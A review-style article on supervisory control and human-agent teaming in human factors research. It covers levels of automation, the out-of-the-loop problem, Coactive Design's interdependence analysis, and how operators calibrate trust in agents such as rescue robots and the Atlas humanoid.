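# Supervisory Control and Human-Agent Teaming: Trust Calibration and Transparency

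## What do supervisory control, teaming, trust calibration and transparency mean?

Supervisory control and human-agent teaming are two ways of dividing work between a person, called the operator, and a machine, called the agent. An agent is software or a robot that senses its surroundings, decides and acts towards a goal with some independence. Under supervisory control, the operator sets tasks for the agent, monitors progress and steps in when needed. In a human-agent team, the operator and the agent pursue a shared goal, and each one's actions depend on the other's.

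In both supervisory control and teaming, the operator has to decide how far to trust the agent. Trust calibration means matching that trust to how well the agent performs. Transparency means telling the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Many designers hope that transparency will improve calibration. Most experiments on these questions come from human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment interact.

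### Supervisory control

Much of the early work concerned undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, particularly in semi-autonomous systems, where a computer does part of the job. The computer can take over the fine movements as long as a person tells it what to do and monitors it.

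The term "supervisory control" comes from the workplace. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator with a manager who gives human staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, it must also "close the loop" by reading its own sensors, comparing the result with its instructions and acting again without waiting for the operator. A thermostat does this in a small way once somebody has set the temperature. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only condenses data for a display, or that turns a command into detailed actions with no immediate feedback.

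Sheridan and Hennessy describe the operator's work as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose the job is to take a nut off a bolt on the seabed with a remote arm. The operator plans the removal and instructs the computer to grip the nut, turn it half a turn, pull, and repeat until it comes free. While the arm works, the operator monitors it and makes small adjustments. If the grip slips, the operator intervenes and takes manual control of the arm. Afterwards, the operator learns from the job for the next bolt. Monitoring and adjusting go on all the time, while lessons feed back into planning only at long intervals. The operator's activity becomes intermittent and involves more thinking than manual work.

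Very simple systems fit the description too. A lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" is overriding an automatic process. Nuclear power plants are at the complex end of the range. Their automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, but operators must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

### Levels and stages of automation

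The usual scale for how much of the work the computer does has ten levels and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the operator |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it judges this necessary |
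| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out if the operator approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is large because the system no longer needs the operator's approval to act, and instead acts unless the operator objects in time.

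A single level on the scale, however, doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. The National Research Council's panel thought that the scale described the choice of an action well, but that gathering information and carrying out the action needed their own scales. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For example, a tool that helps an air traffic controller keep two aircraft apart might collect the radar data automatically and compute from position, heading and speed when the two will meet, so the first two stages are highly automated. It then suggests one change of course, which is level 4 for the decision. If the controller still has to read the instruction to the pilot over the radio,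 the last stage is manual.

The panel also wanted lower levels of automation for riskier decisions. A computer may safely decide to hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the consequences are predictable. Instructing a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may misunderstand or be unable to comply.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee that advises the US government on research, cites critics who find these scales unscientific and object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders reply that levels can change during a task, and that the scales at least give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The scales remain useful for describing what an experiment compared.

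### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the process and handle abnormal conditions. That person gets little practice at the task, but has to take it over when it is most difficult.

An operator who no longer carries out a task loses track of its state, is slow to notice problems, and does badly when taking over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies committee traces it partly to people, who are poor at sustained watching and may trust the machine too much, and partly to machines that give little feedback. Operators also become less engaged as the machine does more. Automation is often meant to free them for other work, so their attention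 is frequently elsewhere.

The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operator is to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, named this effect the automation conundrum. An operator keeps watching a machine that fails once in ten runs, but may never have seen a failure in one that fails once in ten thousand. As failures become rarer, each one is therefore more likely to pass unnoticed.

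*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment on automation failure. Thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation broke down several times. People gained most from having the machine carry out the actions while it worked, but they recovered worse from its failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. The experiment would be weak evidence alone, but the National Academies committee lists the same pattern among the field's general findings, with more automation giving better results when all is well and more problematic ones when things go wrong.

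One remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem is to keep the operator actively involved in the task. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires users to have an active role at any level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it. How much this helps is less certain. According to the National Academies committee, intermediate levels of automation give operators a better picture of the situation than full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

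### From supervision to teaming

Teaming also keeps the person involved, but does so by making the work depend on both parties. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, soldiers and police worked alongside search dogs and drones, and people had to process the drones' data by hand after each flight. The National Academies committee uses the response as an example of joint activity by very different actors, in which the dogs and drones don't have to search the way a human would.

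A smaller scene of that kind has one operator and one tracked robot with a camera and a microphone. Under supervisory control, the operator marks a section of rubble on a map and sends the robot in. The robot picks its own route and reports each part as searched. The operator watches the map, frees the robot when it gets stuck and then assigns the next section.

The same robot and its operator could also search the rubble as a team. The robot picks up a faint sound that it cannot classify, stops, and sends the recording. The operator thinks it could be tapping and calls out over a loudspeaker, while the robot switches off its motors to hear the reply. From the direction of the reply, the robot identifies two cavities it could have come from. The operator knows from the building plans that one of them is a stairwell, and the robot goes there first. Neither the robot nor the operator could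 have chosen its next step without the other's previous one. Researchers call this interdependence, and it comes in several kinds.

The committee adopts a definition of a human-agent team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. A soldier relies heavily on a map and a helmet, but these are tools rather than teammates because they have no interdependent role or shared understanding of the job. A group of people who each report separately to an officer and wait for orders is not a team either. An agent qualifies as a teammate if it can work interdependently and has some autonomy in how it does its part. It does not have to be the human's equal, and researchers in the field generally hold that the human should be in charge.

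The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor because, he argues, it misleads users about what the machine can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it clear that the machine serves the person. The committee sees merit in his argument but keeps the metaphor because it draws attention to coordination, which matters more as machines become more capable. The boundary between supervisory control and teaming is also not sharp in practice. An operator can supervise an agent in the morning and depend on it in the afternoon, and many real systems mix the two.

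### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Lee and See applied the idea to automation in 2004, describing trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator's trust in an agent is therefore a willingness to be vulnerable to what the agent does, based on expectations of it. The operator needs this trust only when the agent's mistakes could have consequences.

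Reliance is the behaviour of following an agent's advice or leaving a task to it. Trust encourages reliance, but a person can have one without the other. An overloaded operator may leave a task to an agent they distrust because they have no time to do it themselves. Another may trust the agent fully and still do the task by hand to stay in practice. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload and risk alongside trust as influences on use, and say that large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. An experiment that records only how often people accept an agent's advice therefore does not measure their trust.

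Trustworthiness, the third term, is how well the agent actually performs what the operator trusts it to do. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, which may differ from the agent's actual trustworthiness. If they underestimate it, they spend time checking functions that work well, and past some point they prefer to do the task themselves.

Suppose the rescue robot finds nine out of ten buried people in dry rubble, but only five out of ten where running water drowns out other sounds. An operator who trusts a "section clear" report equally in both places overtrusts the robot in the wet sections, because the operator's trust exceeds the robot's trustworthiness there. An operator who searches every dry section again by hand undertrusts the robot and loses hours. Overtrust tends to lead to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, which is relying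 on automation too much. Undertrust tends to lead to disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Novices can also rely on automation too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study in which relatively inexperienced operators might hand a task to a computer even though evidence readily available to them showed that they could do it better and faster.

Calibration refers both to how well an operator's trust matches a system's trustworthiness and to the process by which the operator adjusts that trust to match. Good calibration can mean either lowering trust or raising it, and how to score calibration is a separate problem.

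Most of what researchers know about trust in machines comes from studies of supervisory control. In the typical study, as Chiou and Lee describe it in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a person oversees a highly capable system, and the main outcome is usually how well the person detects signals, such as errors. They argue that supplying information will not be enough for teams in the long run, because trust in a team also depends on how the agent responds to the person it works with. They were still developing the instrument to test this, so it is more a proposal than a result.

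### Transparency, situation awareness and workload

"Transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing through" a machine from "seeing into" it. A remote-controlled arm with no noticeable delay is transparent in the first sense, because the operator can forget it is there. Research on trust mostly concerns the second sense, in which the display makes the agent's workings visible. Explainability goes further, clarifying the disclosed information by giving the reasons or causes behind it. Researchers have built several competing models of which information an operator needs.

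Situation awareness and workload come up in nearly every experiment on transparency. Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Workload is the mental effort a task requires. A more transparent display could improve situation awareness but increase workload, since it gives the operator more to read. It could also reduce workload if the operator would otherwise have had to guess what the agent was doing.

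To measure situation awareness, many experimenters use Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop the simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and question the participant. In the rescue scene, they might ask where the robot is, why it has stopped and which section it will enter next. They then count how many answers match the simulator's record. The method gives an objective score, but it needs a task that can be frozen, which rules out most real operations. It also depends on memory, so an operator who knows where on the screen to find the robot's position, and therefore never memorises it, will score badly.

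For workload the standard tool is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that participants fill in after a task. They rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version they also go through all fifteen possible pairs of these items and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a participant picks an item, from zero to five, becomes its weight, and the overall score is

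workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

If a participant rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. Many studies skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average, which is about 48 for the same ratings, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Both versions record how hard the task felt in retrospect, and can easily miss a short spike of overload in a quiet hour.

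## What makes a human and an agent interdependent?

If an operator and a robot each search half of a collapsed building, neither needs to know what the other is doing until they combine their results. But when the robot switches off its motors to hear a reply to the operator's call, as in the earlier rescue scene, the two are carrying out a single action together. This joint action requires a kind of coordination that dividing the search does not.

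### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

The usual starting point is *Organizations in Action* (1967), sociologist James D. Thompson's book about firms, hospitals and other complex organisations. Thompson distinguished three patterns in how work flows between units, which *Interdependence* (Victor and Blackburn, 1987) summarises. In pooled interdependence, no work passes between the units, and each contributes separately to the whole. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. In reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth, so a unit's output returns to it after another unit has worked on it. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives a call centre as an example of pooled work and an assembly line as an example of sequential work.

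Each pattern needs a different kind of coordination. *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) lists Thompson's three kinds as standardisation, plan and mutual adjustment. An operator and a robot that each search half a building need only a common way of marking a room as searched. If the robot maps each room before the operator enters it, they need a schedule. When they call and listen together, they have to adjust to each other as they go. Some later schemes add a fourth type, intensive interdependence, in which all group members work together at once. With one operator and one agent, it differs little from the reciprocal type.

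Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's types only rank interdependence and do not measure it. They cite earlier critics who asked whether three pooled relationships amount to more or less than one reciprocal one. Their own proposal looks at how far each party's results depend on the other's actions. In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager each approve or reject an order from a new customer who may not pay:

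- The sales manager gains 5 if the credit manager approves, whatever the sales manager does. The credit manager has "fate control" over the sales manager.
- The credit manager loses 4 by approving, whatever the sales manager does. This is "reflexive control", because the result depends only on the credit manager's own choice.
- The credit manager also gains 2 if the two decisions match. This gives the sales manager "behaviour control", because the sales manager's choice changes which choice is better for the credit manager.

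With F, R and B for the sizes of these three effects on one party, that party's dependence is

dependence = (F² + B²) ÷ (F² + B² + R²).

It runs from 0 to 1. The sales manager scores 25 ÷ 25, or 1, and the credit manager 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. (Victor and Blackburn print 0.33 for the credit manager, which is the result without squaring.)

Behaviour control distinguishes joint work from divided work. An operator who only needs the robot to finish its half of the building is subject to fate control and cannot affect whether it does. But when the operator has to call out when the motors stop, the right moment to act depends on what the robot is doing, so the operator is subject to behaviour control.

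### Capacity, dependence and the guide dog

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) consider Thompson's types of interdependence relevant to human-machine design but too coarse for a person and a robot working closely on one task. Their method for building robots that can work with people, also called Coactive Design, is based on a series of linked definitions.

Capacity is everything a party needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is and be able to open it. It also needs enough battery charge for the trip, and enough speed if somebody wants the soda within 30 seconds. A party is independent in a given situation if it has all the required capacity and dependent if it lacks any of it, and both terms are defined without reference to other parties.

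Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. Each relationship has a reason, such as a missing capacity, and a remedy, which the designer has to invent. The remedy often creates a new dependency. A guide dog helps a blind person who cannot see where to walk, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog leads. A designer who gives a robot a human helper should also expect new dependencies. The helper needs a picture of the robot's surroundings, which requires a network connection, and somebody has to decide what the robot does when the connection fails.

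Some of these relationships are required and others are optional (Johnson and colleagues call them "hard" and "soft"). A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds requires help with anything heavier. Interdependence is optional when a party could manage alone but would do better with help. For his 2001 thesis, Terrence Fong built a robot that sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question when it could not tell whether an obstacle was passable. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Progress reports, warnings and remarks such as "it has started to rain" are also optional, since the job could go ahead without them. Johnson and colleagues say that, in their experience, how teams handle optional relationships often distinguishes great teams from good ones, but they give no measurements to support this.

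Tests of current AI agents mostly measure capacity. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Only 118 were claimed to cover any of six features of work in organisations, one of which is interdependence between activities. The paper's example of work that gets left out is a personnel officer's task of establishing employees' dates of service after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and several former employees, and some of these sources conflict. The number of people involved does not make such work hard, because many people can work side by side with little coordination if their tasks are independent.

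### Observability, predictability and directability

Parties who depend on each other must be able to see, anticipate and influence what the other is doing. Johnson and colleagues call the corresponding properties observability, predictability and directability. Several of their examples come from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which they remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap.

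Observability means that each party can see the others' status and what they know about the task and its surroundings. Atlas could not recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in the video image. The software positioned the virtual hose using the robot's estimate of its own location, so when the estimate was wrong, the virtual hose drifted off the real one and the operator could see the error. In a desert field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, the robot was not observable in this way. The scientists who sent its commands could not watch it carry them out, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong.

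Predictability means that others can rely on a party's actions when they plan their own. Before Atlas moved an arm, the operator saw a virtual arm in the intended position, green if the robot could reach that position and red if it could not. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) describe an unpredictable program that had learned to play Pac-Man by trial and error. It ignored nearby edible pellets and moved towards a hostile ghost, so a person playing alongside it would not have known where it would go next.

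Directability means that one party can influence what another does, by command, by suggestion or by passing on information that changes the other's plans. Atlas's operator could correct the position the robot was using by dragging the drifting marker back onto the hose. The desert robot again fell short, because only the robot could take some actions and the scientists had no authority over it in those situations.

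All three properties apply in both directions, so the agent also needs a way to follow what the operator is doing. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so the designer aims to provide enough for the particular relationship. Fong's robot needed to send a picture of the obstacle (observability), accept the operator's answer (directability) and reliably ask before driving on (predictability). Johnson and colleagues fill in an "interdependence analysis" table for each task to find such requirements. Observability and predictability together come close to what other researchers call transparency. Directability goes beyond transparency, because an operator can understand a machine perfectly and still be unable to change what it does.

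### The dispute over levels of automation

Designers have traditionally started by asking which tasks to give to the person and which to the machine. Johnson and colleagues regard supervisory control as the best-known example of this approach. They quote an old remark from organisation theory about assigning tasks in this way: "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". These problems still occur in practice, even though the plan does not show them.

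In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that the ten-level scale of automation, which ranks how much the computer does, treats two kinds of activity alike. Generating options, selecting one and starting the action are parts of the task, while requesting, approving and informing are ways in which two parties coordinate.

They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that offers a set of options sits near the bottom of the scale, but if it filters those options and the operator has no other way to learn what they are, it strongly influences the decision. The scale also conflates two meanings of "autonomy", self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient because it can clean a room without help. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover largely lacked because NASA's engineers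 controlled it closely. A machine that can perform every part of a task but never starts one without a human request is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed.

Their most practical objection concerns design decisions. Suppose a computer finds options, waits for the operator's request, and then selects one. If a designer removes the request, the machine gains autonomy, but the operator can no longer direct when a selection happens or see the options that the computer rejected. The scale shows neither loss. An analysis of who depends on whom for what would show both before anyone built the system.

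Some of these objections apply more to how people use the scale than to the scale itself. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank meant their original table to describe a single elementary decision, and that it showed what both the human and the computer did. Later authors shortened the table to a list and applied it to whole systems. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

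The levels of automation are also worth keeping because they describe who holds authority over a decision, which both operators and accident investigators need to know. They also help predict human performance, including how well operators cope when the automation fails. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed choosing levels by their effects on the people who use the system.

Johnson and colleagues agree that such effects are worth measuring, but consider the levels themselves little more than labels, since the designer still has to build and try different versions to compare them. That seems too dismissive, because without a common label for how much each machine did, nobody could apply one experiment's findings about automation failures to a different system. Coactive Design has not removed the need for trial and error either, since Johnson's team had to revise an automated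 grasping routine twice after it failed in use. The team claims that interdependence has more predictive power than the levels, but supports this with worked examples rather than a comparison of designers who used each method.

Shneiderman (2020) separately objects, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, that a single scale implies a machine can only gain control if the person loses it. He thinks a good design can offer high levels of both human control and automation. With Atlas's virtual arm, for example, the software calculated how to move all the joints, which is tedious and difficult to do manually, and the operator decided exactly where the hand should go.

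The levels describe reasonably well who may decide what, but a designer can learn almost nothing from them about what the human and the agent must tell each other.

### What counts as a team?

The levels may leave out interdependence, which might also be enough to make a team. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether interdependence is enough to make people feel part of a team. They had 56 students rank twelve objects, such as a flashlight and a bottle of water, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged information about the objects with a computer and ranked them again. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. They also told half of each group that the student and the computer were the "blue team".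 The computer presented the same information to everyone, and its ranking always differed from the student's by the same amount.

Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The "blue team" label had no detectable effect on any measure. For feeling part of a team, the F-value, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was 12.46 for shared evaluation and 0.88 for the label. Chance alone would produce a value around 1.

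However, the students did the same work in every condition and differed only in their beliefs about the evaluation, so the experiment concerns shared outcomes rather than joint action. It also gives reason to doubt that interdependence will improve trust calibration. Students who believed they shared an evaluation with the computer followed its ranking more closely, although that ranking was a mechanical rearrangement of their own and no better than in the other conditions.

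For Lyons and colleagues, interdependence is one of five things a team needs. The agent must also communicate, make its intentions clear, share with the person an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths, and have agency, meaning the ability and authority to decide when and how to act. In their thought experiment, a fighter pilot's life depends on the autopilot, but the pilot treats it as one of the plane's controls. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot does, but has to hand over control to the drone and count on its help. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". If so, the same machine could be a teammate for one operator and a tool for another. In a survey they cite,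 about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent saw it as a teammate.

The definition in Coactive Design does seem to need an addition like this. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the definition with a railway engine and a goods wagon, which are interdependent because the wagon needs pulling and the engine needs somewhere to put the cargo, but nobody would call the wagon a teammate. In their 2011 article they accept that an agent needs a little independence before it can be interdependent, so the two camps disagree mainly about how much independence it needs.

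Experimenters have not settled on a definition either. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, note that a widely used definition requires the AI to be "acting as team members", which does not help distinguish a teammate from a tool. Their review excluded 111 of 252 papers for using "human-AI team" to mean any system that included people and AI, without further details of the arrangement. They sorted the 53 experimental papers left after screening into five quite different types of team. One experiment had a person and an AI use facial recognition to decide who could enter a building, while another had two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that results from one type carry over to another, and these examples seem different enough to justify that doubt.

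Other critics think the word "teammate" is a mistake. *Cybernetic Models of Existing and Proposed Human-Robot Interaction Structures* repeats a 2007 objection by Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass that researchers had made the robot teammate a guiding goal without properly considering the people who would have to work with it. Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them. Nass was also first author on the desert experiment. Its findings are compatible with the objection, since people may readily accept a machine as a teammate for fifty minutes and be disappointed later.

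In his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman, who prefers the term "supertools", contrasts teammates with "tele-bots", which are mobile, dexterous machines for work in remote places. The reviewer in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* was reminded of Sheridan, whose undersea arms were machines of this kind. Shneiderman's alternative to the robot teammate thus looks a lot like supervisory control.

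Lyons and colleagues would keep the team idea because people have evolved habits of cooperation that make close coordination easier. An operator who can apply these habits to a highly autonomous agent may not have to check it constantly. This is still a hypothesis, and the same habits could lead operators to expect understanding or loyalty that the machine doesn't have. Merely calling an agent a teammate may do less harm than Shneiderman fears, since the "blue team" label changed nothing. But that label was text on a screen in the 1990s, and an agent with a human voice and a name could have a stronger effect. Either way, designers can provide observability, predictability and directability without calling the agent a teammate.

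### Mixing supervision and teaming

Most arrangements lie somewhere between pure delegation and work in which every step depends on the other party, yet much of this disagreement rests on the assumption that a system is either supervised or part of a team. Johnson and colleagues use the history of drones to describe how a technology can move along this range. Engineers first had to make a drone fly stably by itself, and then operators had to decide what to let it do unsupervised. Getting several drones to work well with their operators became important only later.

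One system can also occupy several points on the range at once, as Atlas did with the hose. The operator could not help the robot balance, because signals took at least half a second to cross the network, so the robot walked without help. The robot could not recognise the hose, so it needed the operator to do that. Either could position the hand for the grasp, but neither did so reliably, and the designers let each assist the other.

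The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. In the original version, the operator could only start the replay and wait. The replay often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The designers then made the recording play one step at a time and display each movement in advance. This let the operator see a mistake coming, but the only remedy was to abort and record a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The operator used about fifty of these recordings in the competition's five hose runs, watching half of them play through and stepping in during the rest.

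## Why might interdependence change how operators calibrate trust?

Atlas's operator decided how far to rely on the robot each time they let a recorded grasp play through or stepped in to correct it. In *The Role of Interdependence in Trust* (2021), Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who had developed Coactive Design, argue more generally that an operator who works closely with an agent can learn which parts of its work to trust, rather than having to accept or reject the agent as a whole.

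### From trust to reliance and back

In Johnson and Bradshaw's model, trust is only one of the factors in a decision to rely on an agent. Suppose the operator of the rescue robot is considering sending it into a section with running water. The operator starts with some degree of trust that the robot can do this particular job, then weighs the perceived risk of missing a survivor against the perceived reward of saving an hour. The operator also considers alternatives, such as a search dog, and may simply prefer one of them. If the operator relies on the robot, the outcome raises or lowers their trust, and the next decision starts from that new level.

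This feedback only works if the operator relies on the agent at least sometimes. Someone who never sends the robot into wet rubble will not find out that a new microphone has improved it. Being able to interrupt the agent makes a trial cheaper, as a simple calculation shows. If a success gains the operator G and a failure costs L, relying on the agent pays on average when the operator puts its chance of success above

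L ÷ (G + L).

If a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, the operator must be more than 90% sure of success before relying on the robot. If the operator can stop the robot early enough to reduce the harm to the size of the benefit, being more than 50% sure is enough. This calculation leaves out alternatives and preferences, but it shows how an operator who can intervene could begin with little trust and still collect evidence about the robot's reliability.

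### Why trust based only on results is brittle

Johnson and Bradshaw hold that trust is brittle when a system shows only its results. Suppose the robot's search has four steps: driving to a spot, recording, classifying the sound and reporting. Classification works 80% of the time, and each of the other three steps works 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the search succeeds 0.99³ × 0.80, or about 78%, of the time. An operator who sees only the final reports can learn that more than a fifth of the searches fail, but not why. About nine in ten of the failures involve classification, so an operator who could see the separate steps might keep trusting the driving but listen to the recordings in person.

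Findings about automation in general make it plausible that trust is brittle. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, so their trust erodes quickly after any error. The National Academies committee reports that failures affect trust more than successes do, and that people's trust splits into two clusters when highly reliable automation fails. It adds that individual differences, such as a general disposition to trust, do not explain this split well. The split could arise if some operators excuse the failure and others stop trusting the whole system, but the committee takes it as a sign that distrust may be more than low trust.

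No operator can check everything, however. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance when complexity makes complete understanding impractical. People who cannot verify a system's output calibrate their trust from cues they can observe, which *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) lists as performance, communication and the course of the interaction. Observability, predictability and directability give the operator better cues. The operator can watch a single step, compare what the robot announced with what it did, or test it by asking a colleague to knock behind a wall and sending the robot to listen. Meanwhile, they can trust it partially, letting it drive but making the final judgment themselves.

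### Four kinds of trust in one system

The interdependence analysis table from Coactive Design makes partial trust explicit. It has a row for each part of a task and columns for who might perform that part and who might support them. Colours show how capable each party is. A performer is green if it can do the work alone, yellow if it can do so but not with full reliability, orange if it needs help, and red if it cannot do the work at all. Johnson and Bradshaw use an aircraft collision-avoidance system to show, row by row, how a pilot's trust can differ from the system's ability.

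| Part of the task | System's ability | Pilot's trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing cooperating traffic | Able | Trusts it | Justified trust |
| Sensing other traffic | Unable | Does not trust it | Justified mistrust |
| Choosing the manoeuvre | Imperfect | Trusts it fully | Unjustified trust |
| Flying the manoeuvre | Able | Does not trust it | Unjustified mistrust |

Cooperating traffic means aircraft that transmit information about themselves. The system can pick up these signals, so the pilot is right to rely on it to detect such aircraft. It cannot detect a glider without a transmitter. The pilot knows this, justifiably mistrusts the system in this case, and keeps looking out of the window.

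The pilot trusts the system too much when it chooses a manoeuvre, accepting whatever it proposes even though it sometimes chooses a poor one. The pilot also trusts it too little to carry out the manoeuvre, and may lose time by insisting on flying by hand when the system could do so competently. If a researcher asked the pilot for a single rating of trust in "the system", these two errors would partly cancel out and the rating might look reasonable.

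The errors also need different remedies. A designer could correct the unjustified trust by showing the pilot the traffic and the options the system considered, and letting the pilot choose a different option. To correct the unjustified mistrust, the system could display the path it is about to fly and let the pilot keep both hands on the controls during the manoeuvre. After several uneventful manoeuvres, the pilot might let it fly alone. Explaining the sensors better would do little to correct either error.

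The rows are not entirely separate, though. If the system cannot sense a nearby glider, it may choose a manoeuvre that leads straight towards the glider. A pilot who mistrusts the sensing therefore has a reason to mistrust the choice of manoeuvre too, but only when undetected traffic is likely.

Filling in the ability column also requires knowing how well the system performs. A designer can learn this from thousands of simulated encounters, but few pilots will meet enough real ones to learn how often the system chooses badly. Working closely with an agent gives operators good evidence about what it does often, but much less about how it handles rare emergencies. The example illustrates that an operator's trust can be right in some respects and wrong in others, but it isn't an experiment and doesn't show whether interdependence would correct the errors.

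### Trust in a partner that responds

Johnson and Bradshaw's table records whether the agent can do something. Erin Chiou and John D. Lee, in *Trusting Automation* (2021), also consider how the agent behaves towards the person. In their relational view, trust grows or shrinks through repeated interactions in which each party's choices affect the other, and it depends on how the agent responds to the person's interests. Research based on supervisory control mostly misses this, because the machine in that arrangement has few choices that could help or hurt the operator.

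They describe such dealings with "situation structures", which set out each party's choices and how the outcomes depend on the other's choices. The sales manager and credit manager who each had to approve an order were in one. Some structures require only coordination, where two parties who want the same thing have to get the timing or arrangement right. Others require cooperation, where someone has to give up an individual benefit for the joint goal. A partner that gives something up to help passes what psychologists call a strain test, which strengthens trust.

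An operator may then distrust an agent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The National Academies committee, which draws heavily on Chiou and Lee's article, points out that people may distrust an agent because it acts on more information than they have. For example, the rescue robot might stop following a promising sound because another robot has detected gas. An operator who doesn't know about the gas would think the robot had left a survivor behind. An operator may also suspect that someone has hacked the agent, even if it has performed well.

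Situation structures also show when calibration helps little. Chiou and Lee note that calibration does not matter when the person and the automation have highly correlated performance. Suppose the robot misjudges ten recordings in a hundred and the operator would misjudge the same ten. Knowing which ten to distrust does not help, because the operator would judge them no better. It can also be right to rely on an agent that is worse at a task than the operator, if that frees the operator for something more important.

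What Chiou and Lee want designers to add is responsivity, the degree to which automation adapts effectively to the person and the situation. In later work on measuring it, Chiou and Jessica Lee sorted 15 known problems between people and machines into five working criteria:

- *Ability*: the machine has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it doesn't.
- *Human-centred*: it anticipates the person's needs and notices when they have missed a signal.
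- *Collaboration*: it makes clear who does what, and takes the initiative where that is appropriate.
- *Contextualisation*: it keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- *Prioritisation*: it puts shared goals first, even if they conflict with those of the person it is working with.

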